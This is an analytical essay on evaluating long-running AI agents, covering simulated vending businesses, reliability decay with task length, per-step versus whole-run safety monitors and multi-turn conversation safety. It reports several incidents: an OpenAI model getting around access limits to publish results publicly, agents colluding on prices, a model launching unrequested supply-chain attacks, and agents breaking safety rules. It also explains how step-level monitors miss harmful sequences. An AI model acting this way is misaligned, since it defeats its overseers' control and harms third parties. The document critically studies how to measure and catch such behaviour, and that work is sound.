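Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length can't be the only cause of the agents' failures. They compared the day an agent's history filled its memory with the day its sales stopped, and across nine models the correlation between the two was only 0.167. On average, Sonnet's memory filled on day 51 and its sales stopped on day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its memory filled on day 32.

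The gaps between the two days support this conclusion better than the correlation does, because leaving out one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises the correlation from 0.167 to 0.81. Even the higher correlation wouldn't prove that memory was the cause, since a model that uses few tokens per simulated day will reach both points later.

The comparison also doesn't rule out forgetting as a cause. Once the memory is full, each new message pushes out an old one, and the agent may need the lost fact weeks later. But in the one experiment that varied memory size, GPT-4o mini did worse with larger memories.

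#### What five runs and one person can show

The five runs show that Sonnet could run the business well and could also abandon it, but they are too few to show how often either happens. With two unprofitable runs out of five, the 95% interval for the true share of unprofitable runs is about 5% to 85%.

The mean is also uncertain. Given the figures above, Sonnet's five results must have a standard deviation of at least $1,580, so the standard error of the mean is at least $700. A rough 95% interval for the mean would run from below $300 to above $4,000. That range includes the person's $844, so the test doesn't establish that Sonnet beats this person on average, let alone people in general.

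The human result comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how much a person's results vary. The participant thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played, which is plausible but is only their own estimate. The worst of five runs will also tend to look worse than a single run, as Backlund and Petersson acknowledge. The person's run was also shorter than some of the models' runs, covering 67 simulated days in five hours, while o3-mini reached day 222.

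### Newer simulated businesses

The successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Each run is now scored by its money balance at the end of the year, and the headline figure is still an average of five runs.

In a version where several agents compete, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. That figure depends on the opponents, so it isn't comparable with the score of an agent working alone. It also doesn't show how the agents earned the money. They coordinated prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. A company that would face prosecution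 for price-fixing needs to know how many runs included price coordination.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the spread between runs. Its agent manages 20 vending machines in factories, offices and other places for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and sending someone to a machine costs 35 yuan per day. Each model had three runs. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that restocks the machines by fixed rules.

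| Operator | Mean final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | Runs that beat the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 3 of 3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 0 of 3 |
| Conventional program | 211 | – | – |

The mean is enough to decide whether to replace the program with one of these agents, because any single run would lead to the same decision. Shi and colleagues similarly note that a few bad runs can't explain the weak averages. All 15 runs ended with more money than they started with.

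The mean is less useful for forecasting one Kimi K3 run, since the standard deviation is almost half the mean. The standard deviation is itself uncertain with three runs: if the results are normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from half to about six times the measured one. All the runs also used one simulated world with the same random seed, the number that fixes its chance events, so the table doesn't show how the agents would cope with different conditions.

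#### Good averages along the way, poor results at the end

AutoVend also shows how measures averaged over days and machines can make the wrong agent look best. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock of the five models, 0.16%. It also set the best prices for what was on its shelves, losing 1.32 yuan of expected profit per machine per day compared with the best prices the researchers could find, while GPT-6.1 Sol lost 30.18 yuan. But GPT-6.1 Sol finished with three times as much money, partly because it kept its machines full. Sonnet's machines were completely empty on 25% of machine-days, which these measures don't penalize because an empty machine has no stock to waste or misprice.

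Performance also got worse during the runs. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly on days 136–165 than on days 16–45. Shi and colleagues caution that conditions in the simulation also changed, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents became less competent.

The logs show that some runs repeated their mistakes. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried four times to send out four units of a product when only three were left, then corrected itself. It made the same four requests on day 168. One Kimi K3 run ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, including 80 more units of a product that wasn't selling and already had 2,158 units in the warehouse. Unlike Sonnet's runs in Vending-Bench, these runs kept going.

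### Success on longer tasks

Longer tasks should succeed less often even if the agent stays as careful as it was at the start. If steps fail independently at a constant rate, a task four times as long succeeds at the short task's success rate raised to the fourth power, so 80% becomes 41%. The success rate has to fall below this curve to show that errors compound faster than they would if steps were independent.

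A steeper fall could still have two explanations. The agent may become more likely to fail as the run goes on, which would be a loss of coherence, or the long tasks may contain harder steps. Clustered failures, as explained earlier, usually make the fall shallower.

#### Ten models on four lengths of task

A study from March 2026 tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. It divided the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need to complete them, with the "very long" group covering tasks of two hours or more. Each model attempted every task three times with each of two agent designs, for a total of 23,392 runs.

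With the standard design, mean success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones. The study calls this a *reliability decay curve*. The ranking of models also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on short tasks, at 94.9%, but was fourth on very long ones, at 66.7%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were about equal on short tasks, at 74.7% and 75.8%, but on very long ones Llama's success rate was 54.5% and Qwen3's was 34.3%.

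The study claims that, for most models, reliability falls faster with task length than it would if steps were independent. It assumes long tasks are about four times as long as short ones. For Qwen3 30B, for example, this predicts 33.0% success on long tasks, but actual success was 22.2%. The table applies the same calculation to all ten models.

| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, measured |
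|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 79% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 85% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 43% | 44% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31% | 37% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 30% | 63% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted. On medium tasks, assumed to be twice as long as short ones, six did worse than predicted, two of them by less than two points. So the data don't support the general claim, though several of the weaker models score much lower on medium tasks than on short ones.

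The comparison is also weak because the groups contain different tasks. Human time is a poor guide to the number of steps, since some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. As tasks got longer, partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

The study also reports that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones, and takes this as a sign of correlated errors. A more natural reading is that the very long tasks were harder from the beginning. Every run also had fixed limits on steps and on how much text the model could read, so some long runs may have failed by reaching one of them.

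#### Measures of variance and collapse

The *variance amplification factor* in the same study is the variance of success on longer tasks divided by the variance on shorter ones. The best models had the highest values, about 2.4 to 2.6, and the study recommends choosing models that score high on both the factor and long-task success.

But the variance of a pass-or-fail result with success rate $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so the factor adds almost no information beyond the success rates. Qwen3 32B succeeded on 72.7% of short and medium tasks and 48.8% of longer ones, which gives a variance ratio of $0.250/0.198=1.26$, the reported value. A model that always succeeded on longer tasks would score 0, so an evaluator who prefers high values would reject it.

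The *meltdown onset point* is meant to mark the step at which a run collapses. It counts a meltdown when the entropy of the agent's tool calls over five steps exceeds 1.711 bits, which requires at least four different kinds of call.

An agent's actions might have high entropy because it is flailing or because it is exploring a problem sensibly. This could explain why DeepSeek V3, one of the best models on very long tasks, had the most "meltdowns" on them, in 19% of runs. The measure would also miss failures like o3-mini's 1,300 useless messages, because an agent that repeats one command forever has an entropy of zero. The study leaves checking the measure against hand-labelled runs to future work.

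Splitting a long task into short ones helps if someone checks each piece and reruns the failures. The study advises splitting very long tasks and estimates that this would raise Qwen3 30B's success from 34.3% to its short-task rate of 75.8%. But 75.8% is the rate for a single piece, and every piece has to succeed. Four independent pieces would all succeed only 33% of the time.

#### Lengthening the same tasks

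Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) control task length more directly in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens simple tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks into one. They collected 3,132 runs with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms.

Success fell sharply beyond a certain length in all four settings. With the robot arms, GPT-5's success rate fell from 92.6% at the shortest length to 40.7%, 25.9% and then 7.4% as the tasks got longer.

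Wang, Bai and colleagues write that small errors compound across steps, but they don't compare their results with the curve for independent steps. For the robot arms, the success rate clearly falls more steeply than that curve. If subtasks failed independently, a drop from 92.6% to 40.7% would take about 12 times as many subtasks, but the benchmark's levels differ by only a few.

However, the model writes its whole plan before the arms move, so it can't drift off course during a run or respond to what happens. The result shows that longer plans are much harder to write correctly. One reason is that an arm already holding one cube can't pick up another.

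For websites and operating systems, the choice of tasks exaggerates the fall. The researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. A model that solves a task 80% of the time will often pass this screening and then fail a later attempt, even if the task hasn't been lengthened. Because the screening sets the baseline at 100%, the independence formula predicts 100% at every length, so any failure looks like compounding.

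Their analysis of the causes doesn't show compounding either. They had a language model sort the failures into seven categories, one of which was the accumulation of earlier errors. That category accounted for 0.1% of the failures on operating-system tasks and none elsewhere, while planning errors were the most common cause in every setting. The labels are uncertain because the researchers compared the model's labels with a person's on only 40 runs, too few to test a rare category. A planning error early in a run could also cause later steps to fail.

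To find out whether an agent loses coherence, an evaluator should give it the same subtask on its own, early in a run, and late in a run, then compare the success rates, counting only runs with no earlier errors. Of the studies discussed so far, APIFlow-Bench comes closest to this design, and it did not find that failures compound faster than they would if the steps were independent.

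## Safety checks that pass each step and miss the sequence

Many safety controls check an agent's actions one at a time. They block forbidden actions, refer sensitive ones to a person and let the rest through. The share of actions that a control handles correctly is a step average, so it has the weaknesses described earlier.

### A sequence nobody would have approved

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. It behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only in a company chat channel, but it spent an hour getting around the limits on outside access and then published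 the results in a public code repository. In another case, each step could look acceptable on its own, but the sequence led to an outcome that would not have been approved. OpenAI paused internal deployment.

The harm came from the combination of steps. Scoring each step separately can't detect this, as the refund agent with two customers showed. The length of the runs mattered too. Suppose a restriction stops 99% of attempts to get past it. Its step score is 99% whether a model gives up after one attempt or makes 100 independent attempts, but the first model gets past it in 1% of runs and the second in 63%.

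#### Tests built from incidents

OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new adversarial tests because it thinks an evaluation should match the mix and length of runs in real use. It found that improving on these tests also led to safer behaviour in production, though it gives no figures. Its models also remembered instructions less well in long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better.

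OpenAI built a monitor for deployment that tracks the whole run as it develops. It checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, and it can pause the session and alert the user.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

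OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always attempt the same action again in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. A replay may therefore have no incident only because the model didn't try. Judging the safeguards from the replay requires the number of attempts and the share that the safeguards caught, and OpenAI published neither.

Evaluators can also disagree about severity. One of the missed incidents was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it did no damage because it timed out. Judged by its outcome, the incident was minor, but an evaluator might grade it by what the command would have done.

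On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but argued that the fixes mostly catch the model's attempts without removing its motive for them. He doubted that the model had simply forgotten its instructions, and he saw no explanation of how the safeguards would catch behaviour that nobody anticipated. The last objection applies to any test built from incidents, because such a test contains only failures that someone noticed. It can show whether a known failure has become rarer, but not how often the next model will fail in a new way.

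### Long conversations

In a conversation, each step is a turn. A test that sends one message and grades one reply measures only the first turn. It predicts later turns only if the chance of an unsafe reply stays the same throughout, which is the stationarity condition from the section on pooled results.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that this condition can fail. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) addressed cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. The next day, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, a spokesperson said that the safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become "less reliable in long interactions", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

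Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an updated model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance rose from 77% to 91% on suicide-related conversations and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependency. OpenAI also put reliability in longer, more difficult conversations at over 95%.

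A 95% success rate means different things for a user depending on whether it counts conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations go well, one in 20 doesn't. If 95% of replies are good and failures are independent, about 64% of conversations with 20 replies contain at least one bad reply.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* explains that these tests use deliberately hard cases that existing models were not yet handling well, so the error rates are not representative of average traffic. Choosing cases this way may also overstate the newer model's improvement, because the tests leave out cases that the old model handled well and the new one might not.

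OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates that help the model notice risk as it emerges over time. A message that seems harmless on its own can mean something different given what the person wrote earlier.

#### What happens after the first turn

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests the medical safety of Japanese language models in conversations, also found that safety falls after the first turn. The median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Models specialised for medicine did worse, scoring below 4.0 by the third turn. The average of the three medians is about 7.2, which matches none of them.

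*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations in which a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful goal. The share of the assistant's replies that were safe started high and fell, while the share of the user's messages that the judge classified as safe generally rose. A filter that checked only incoming messages would therefore have flagged fewer of them as the replies got worse.

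The study attributes the fall to the user's persistence and doesn't claim that length alone causes it. It also notes that the safety rates depend partly on the model that served as judge. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains models on images and text to stay safe over several turns, also reports that longer dialogues contain stronger attacks, because the attacker adapts.

The effect of length also differs between models. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested three models on yes-or-no questions within longer conversations. As conversations with misleading content got longer, Qwen2.5 became slightly less accurate and was also less likely to answer "I don't know". DeepSeek's accuracy didn't change, and it said "I don't know" more often. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the drop measured on one model applies to another.

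*SaFeR-Steer* reports measures of whole dialogues: whether any turn was unsafe, whether all turns passed, how safe the worst turn was, whether the final turn failed, and the chance of getting through turn 8 without a failure. The last is the survival probability introduced earlier for runs of steps. Suppose the chance of a first unsafe reply is 1% at turn 1 and rises by one percentage point each turn, to 8% at turn 8. A single-turn test would report 99% safety. The chance of a clean conversation through turn 8 is

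$$0.99\times0.98\times\dots\times0.92\approx0.69,$$

so about 31% of conversations would contain an unsafe reply.

### Benchmarks that label whole runs

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,000 artificial agent runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, for testing whether a model can judge a run. The runs average nine turns and together use 1,954 different tools. Each scenario has a safe version, in which the agent avoids or handles the risk, and an unsafe one. In some runs, an early and apparently harmless step becomes dangerous several turns later. Each run has a single verdict, with no labels for individual steps. Five reviewers audited the full set and changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

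The table shows how well some models judged these runs. Recall is the share of unsafe runs that the judge flagged, precision is the share of flagged runs that were unsafe, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical judge.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 68.5% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 76.1% | 75.0% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, trained on agent runs | 88.9% | 59.2% | 71.1% |
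| Llama Guard 4 | 30.9% | 63.8% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-Guard, judging only the last response | 0.4% | 40.0% | 0.8% |
| A judge that flags every run | 100% | 49.7% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.4 has the best F1, but it beats the judge that flags everything by only about ten points. It caught about 433 of the 497 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged about 199 of the 503 safe ones. If a company had 5,000 refund runs a year and 1% were unsafe, GPT-5.4 would, at the same rates, catch about 44 of the 50 unsafe runs and wrongly flag almost 2,000 safe ones. Only about 2% of its flags would be correct. Its precision is much higher on the test because half of the test's runs are unsafe.

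#### Judging the last turn, a step or the whole run

Qwen3-Guard caught about 2 of the 497 unsafe runs. Under its standard instructions, it checks whether the assistant's last response contains prohibited content, but the harm was often in an earlier step. An agent can do harm in the middle of a run and then finish with a polite summary.

*AgentDoG* (2026), which describes a family of models trained to judge agent runs, found the same problem on an earlier version of ATBench with 500 runs. Three guard models, including Qwen3-Guard, often overlooked unsafe intermediate steps and caught between 6.8% and 16.4% of the unsafe runs, while AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B caught 95.6%.

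This comparison overstates the effect of checking the whole run because it changes several other things at once. The guard models check for categories such as violence and self-harm, while many of the failures in ATBench are unauthorised or careless actions. The same process generated AgentDoG's training runs and the test runs, although with different tools. AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B's F1 fell from 93.0% on the earlier version of ATBench to 71.1% on the later one.

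*StepGuard* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B against the model it was built from. AgentDoG's training raised the model's average F1 on whole runs but lowered it on single steps. *StepGuard*'s own model scored about the same on both, with an F1 of 83.3% on runs and 84.1% on steps. Judging one well doesn't guarantee judging the other well, so an evaluator has to test a judge on runs if it will judge runs and on steps if it will judge steps.

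*AgentDoG* calls a run unsafe if at least one of its steps is unsafe. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines a kind of failure in which every step is safe in its immediate context but the run still violates a safety rule, as when an agent reads an internal document containing credentials and then sends an email. The two definitions agree if the judge marks the email as an unsafe step, which it can do when it sees the run's history, as with the refund agent that verifies Ann and pays Ben.

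#### When to interrupt

Judging a run only after it ends is too late to prevent an irreversible failure. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a model can stop a run at the right moment. Each of its 1,139 artificial runs starts normally, shows an early sign of danger, and then reaches a trigger, after which the harm is irreversible. In one example, the early sign is a warning that some files are critical assets, and the trigger is the agent's command to delete them all without confirmation.

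The monitor reads the history up to each turn and decides whether to interrupt. An interruption is "perfect" if it comes at or after the early sign but before the trigger, and names the right type of risk. GPT-4o did best of 16 models, with perfect interruptions in 40.74% of runs. On average, the models interrupted 46.6% of runs too early and 0.4% too late.

If the evaluator scored only whether the monitor acted before the harm, a monitor that interrupted every run on the first turn would get a perfect score, even though it would make the agent useless. Some early interruptions seem to be reactions to words like "transfer" or "knife". When Sun and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from interrupting too early to interrupting at the right time in 115 runs. Each of the three open-weight models in this comparison did so in only 25 to 27 runs.

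GPT-4o's lead is less certain than it looks because GPT-4o also produced the first set of labels for the early signs and triggers. A second model labelled the runs independently, and people then checked all of them, agreeing with the models' labels 90.4% of the time. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often a monitor would interrupt harmless work, because every run leads to a hazard.

#### The limits of recorded runs

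Both benchmarks are open-loop tests of the judge, so the recorded agent can't react to being interrupted. OpenAI's long-horizon model often responded to a restriction by trying another way. Li and colleagues also stress that ATBench tests judges and doesn't measure how often deployed agents behave unsafely. Their runs are artificial and average nine turns, so they provide little evidence about the refund agent's 100 steps, and even less about an agent that works for days.

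The alternative is to let an agent act in a controlled environment. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, built 1,600 test cases, each with a harmful goal, a starting state and a program that checks whether the harm happened. The program determines this from the agent's tool calls and the final state of the environment, not from what the agent claims to have done. An automated attacker adapts to the agent's behaviour during the run.

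Attacks on four widely used agent products succeeded up to 93.9% of the time on average when the attacker controlled both the user's messages and some of the tool results. This figure comes from deliberate attacks, so a company can't use it to forecast accidents in ordinary work.

### When one successful run is enough

For dangerous capabilities, the best run matters most. AISI uses a simulated network on which a complete cyberattack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

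Models that average 16 of 32 steps can pose very different risks. One that always gets stuck after step 16 never completes the attack, while one that completes all 32 steps in half of its attempts and none in the rest has the same average. If a model averages $m$ of 32 steps, and $m$ is at most 31, the share of attempts that complete the attack can be anything from 0 to $m/32$.

The completion count doesn't determine the average either. Three complete runs in ten guarantee only that the average is at least 9.6 steps, which is lower than Opus 4.6's average. Average steps are useful for tracking progress before any model can finish, when every completion rate is zero. But the average can also rise because a model gets better at the easy early steps, while the step that blocks the attack remains just as hard.

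With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% interval for the completion rate is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 30% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of at least one success. This assumes that failed attempts don't alert the defender.

AISI's September 2026 result on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from a pre-release version, tested entirely in simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers it relies on. Nobody had requested the attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

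The share of runs with an attack is the right measure here because one such attack is enough to cause harm. If runs are independent and conditions match the test's, ten runs would include at least one attack 97% of the time for Astra and 48% of the time for Sol. The evaluator should report runs with an attack separately from task success, as with METR's cheating runs, because the agent may also have completed its task.

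Counting only completed harm can also miss violations. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful requests with and without "skills", reusable written instructions for ordinary tasks. Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them. In 24 of the 50, the agent took at least one action that broke the safety rules but didn't achieve the harmful goal. A test of ability should count completed attacks, but a test of whether an agent follows its rules should count every run with a violation.

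### Where checking single steps is enough

Checking each step separately is faster and cheaper than rereading the whole session at every step. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a tool for checking agents' actions before they take effect, notes that most guardrails in production check one call at a time. A typical Claude Code session exceeds 100,000 tokens. If a session grows evenly to that length over 100 steps, a monitor that rereads everything each time processes about 5 million tokens, 50 times as many as one that reads each step once.

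*AgentTrust* reduces computation by storing earlier results and checking mainly what has changed. It also looks for seven known harmful sequences, such as those used to steal data. Looking for known sequences takes less computation than an open-ended judgment of the whole run, but it finds only the sequences on the list.

Step checks are also easier to validate. A program can test a payment limit against thousands of amounts, and nobody will dispute the correct answers. Labelling whole runs takes more work, and explaining what went wrong is harder still. When three annotators independently classified how 50 unsafe ATBench runs had failed, they matched the final labels only 67.3% of the time.

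Checks on single steps can also work well. Zhang and colleagues added a guard that checks each tool call before the agent carries it out. On the three benchmarks, it reduced the share of runs with an unsafe action by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points, while the agents kept some of the improvement that skills had given them on ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured the guard's effect on whole runs, although it checked one step at a time.

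For the refund agent, a check on each action is enough in two situations:

- **The harm is visible in one action.** A payment over the limit is wrong whatever came before it, and the check can stop it before the money leaves.
- **The relevant history fits in a short record.** With a list of verified customers and a running total of refunds for each, a program can catch an unverified payee or a split refund without rereading the run.

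A company can't write such a record for harms it hasn't thought of, or when the rule is as broad as "don't work around the controls". Those cases need a judge that sees the whole run. The company should first test the judge on runs as long as the company's own, with a realistic share of safe ones.

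## Checking on data whether an average predicts the outcome

A description of the task can be enough to rule out an average, but showing that an average predicts the outcome requires recorded runs with known outcomes. Those outcomes should come from a different source than the step scores. For the refund agent, a language model could score each step from 0 to 1, and a program could determine the outcome by comparing the final payment table with the refunds the policy allows. If the same model judged both, its mistakes would affect both the scores and the outcomes, making the average look like a better predictor than it is.

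### The check on a small example

Suppose a company compares two refund agents, X and Y, on four runs each. In each run, the agent handles one request in five steps. The scores are invented.

| Run | Read request | Verify identity | Look up order | Pay | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | success |
| X2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | success |
| X3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | success |
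| X4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | failure |
| Y1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | success |
| Y2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | failure |
| Y3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | failure |
| Y4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | failure |

The evaluator first computes several single-number summaries of each run, such as the mean score, the lowest score, the last step's score, and the number of steps that score below a threshold, here 0.5.

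The next question is how well each number separates successful runs from failed ones. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a better number than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{success}}>s_{\text{failure}})+\tfrac12\,P(s_{\text{success}}=s_{\text{failure}}).$$

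An AUROC of 1 means the metric separates successes from failures perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, failed runs tend to score higher than successful ones. In the example, four successes and four failures make 16 pairs. The successful run has the higher mean in seven pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC of the mean is 7.5/16, or 0.47.

| Number for each run | Average for X | Average for Y | Agent it favours | AUROC, all runs | AUROC within X | AUROC within Y |
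|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.76 | 0.88 | Y | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lowest score | 0.58 | 0.43 | X | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last step | 0.80 | 1.00 | Y | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Steps below 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | X | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Agent X succeeds in three of four runs and agent Y in one of four, but Y has the higher mean score. X does mediocre work on every step, including steps where that does no harm, while Y is flawless except when it gets the identity check or the payment wrong. Within each agent, every successful run has a higher mean than every failed run. An evaluator who tested the mean on one agent at a time would therefore conclude that it predicts success, and would buy the wrong agent by comparing the two means.

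So the evaluator also has to check how each metric ranks systems. With several systems, one way is to count the pairs that the metric and the true success rate rank in the same order. *Kendall's tau* is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Two systems make only one pair, so the example shows that a reversal can happen but not how often it does.

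The lowest score predicts the outcome perfectly here only because the example is small and clean. If a grader wrongly gives a low score to 1% of good steps, about 63% of flawless 100-step runs will contain at least one low score. An evaluator who tries many summary statistics and keeps the best one will also overrate it, because some of its success is luck. Choosing the statistic on half of the tasks and measuring its AUROC on the other half is safer.

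#### Comparing with independent steps

The evaluator should then compare the share of failed runs with the share expected if steps failed independently. Suppose a test has 1,000 runs of 100 steps each, and the grader marks 0.1% of steps as failed. From the earlier table, 9.5% of runs would contain a failed step if failures were independent, and at most 10% would however the failures were distributed.

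- If about 9.5% of runs fail, the independence formula describes runs of this length well enough. It may not do so at other lengths.
- If 3% fail, either the failures cluster or the agent repairs some of them. Counting the runs that contain a failed step shows which. If they also make up 3% of the total, each has about 3.3 failed steps on average, so the failures cluster.
- If 18% fail, at least 8% of all runs failed without a single marked step. The grader is missing something, such as a customer who receives money after the agent verified someone else.

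The last case is the most useful to know about, because combining the marks differently would not help.

#### Repeating the check by length and by task

Failed runs are often longer than successful ones. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands averaged 99 steps in failed runs and 54 in successful ones, while SWE-agent averaged 180 in failed runs and 152 in successful ones.

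A longer run has more chances to contain a low score, so the lowest score and the count of low scores may predict failure only because they reflect run length. The evaluator can check this by grouping runs of similar length and calculating the AUROC in each group. A long run may be a sign that the agent is stuck, so a predictor that works through length can still be useful. But counting steps needs no grader, so a grader that reads every step should predict failure better than the step count does.

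Task difficulty causes a similar problem. If hard tasks have low step scores and many failures, the scores will differ between failed and successful runs even if they don't help explain why one attempt at a task succeeds and another fails. Comparing attempts at the same task avoids this, but it requires tasks with mixed results, which can be scarce. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 bugs. It fixed 77 every time and 28 never, so only 45 could be used for such a comparison.

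### Which steps carry the information

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of ways to combine step signals. The researchers tested five open-weight models on three sets of research questions, most of which require long web searches. Each model attempted every question eight times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The researchers also calculated four measures of uncertainty from the models' token probabilities. They then combined each signal over the run in six ways: the mean, the highest value, the lowest, the last, and the mean of the last three or last five values.

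The model's confidence at the last step was the best predictor overall, with an average AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For three of the four probability measures, the highest uncertainty in the run was most often the best predictor. The mean over all steps was not most often the best predictor for any signal. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier result on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, where the AUROC was 0.913 for confidence at the last step and 0.783 for the mean.

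These signals are the models' own uncertainty, not grades of whether each step was correct, so the study doesn't show that an average of grades would predict outcomes equally badly. The AUROC also doesn't measure whether confidence matches the success rate. Halfway through the runs, the models' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Confidence could still have a high AUROC if it were higher in the runs that succeeded than in those that failed.

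But halfway through a run, the signals barely predicted failure. None had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point, and taking the lowest confidence so far raised the figure only to 0.62. A monitor that predicts failure whenever confidence is below 90 would catch 96% of the failing runs at the halfway point, but only 64% of the runs it flagged would fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, it would catch 76% of failing runs, and 88% of the runs it flagged would fail.

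Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents switched to a new line of search at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search it later abandons is a poor predictor of whether its final answer is correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in the steps before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. Those later steps are also closer to the end of the run, so the switch may not explain the whole rise.

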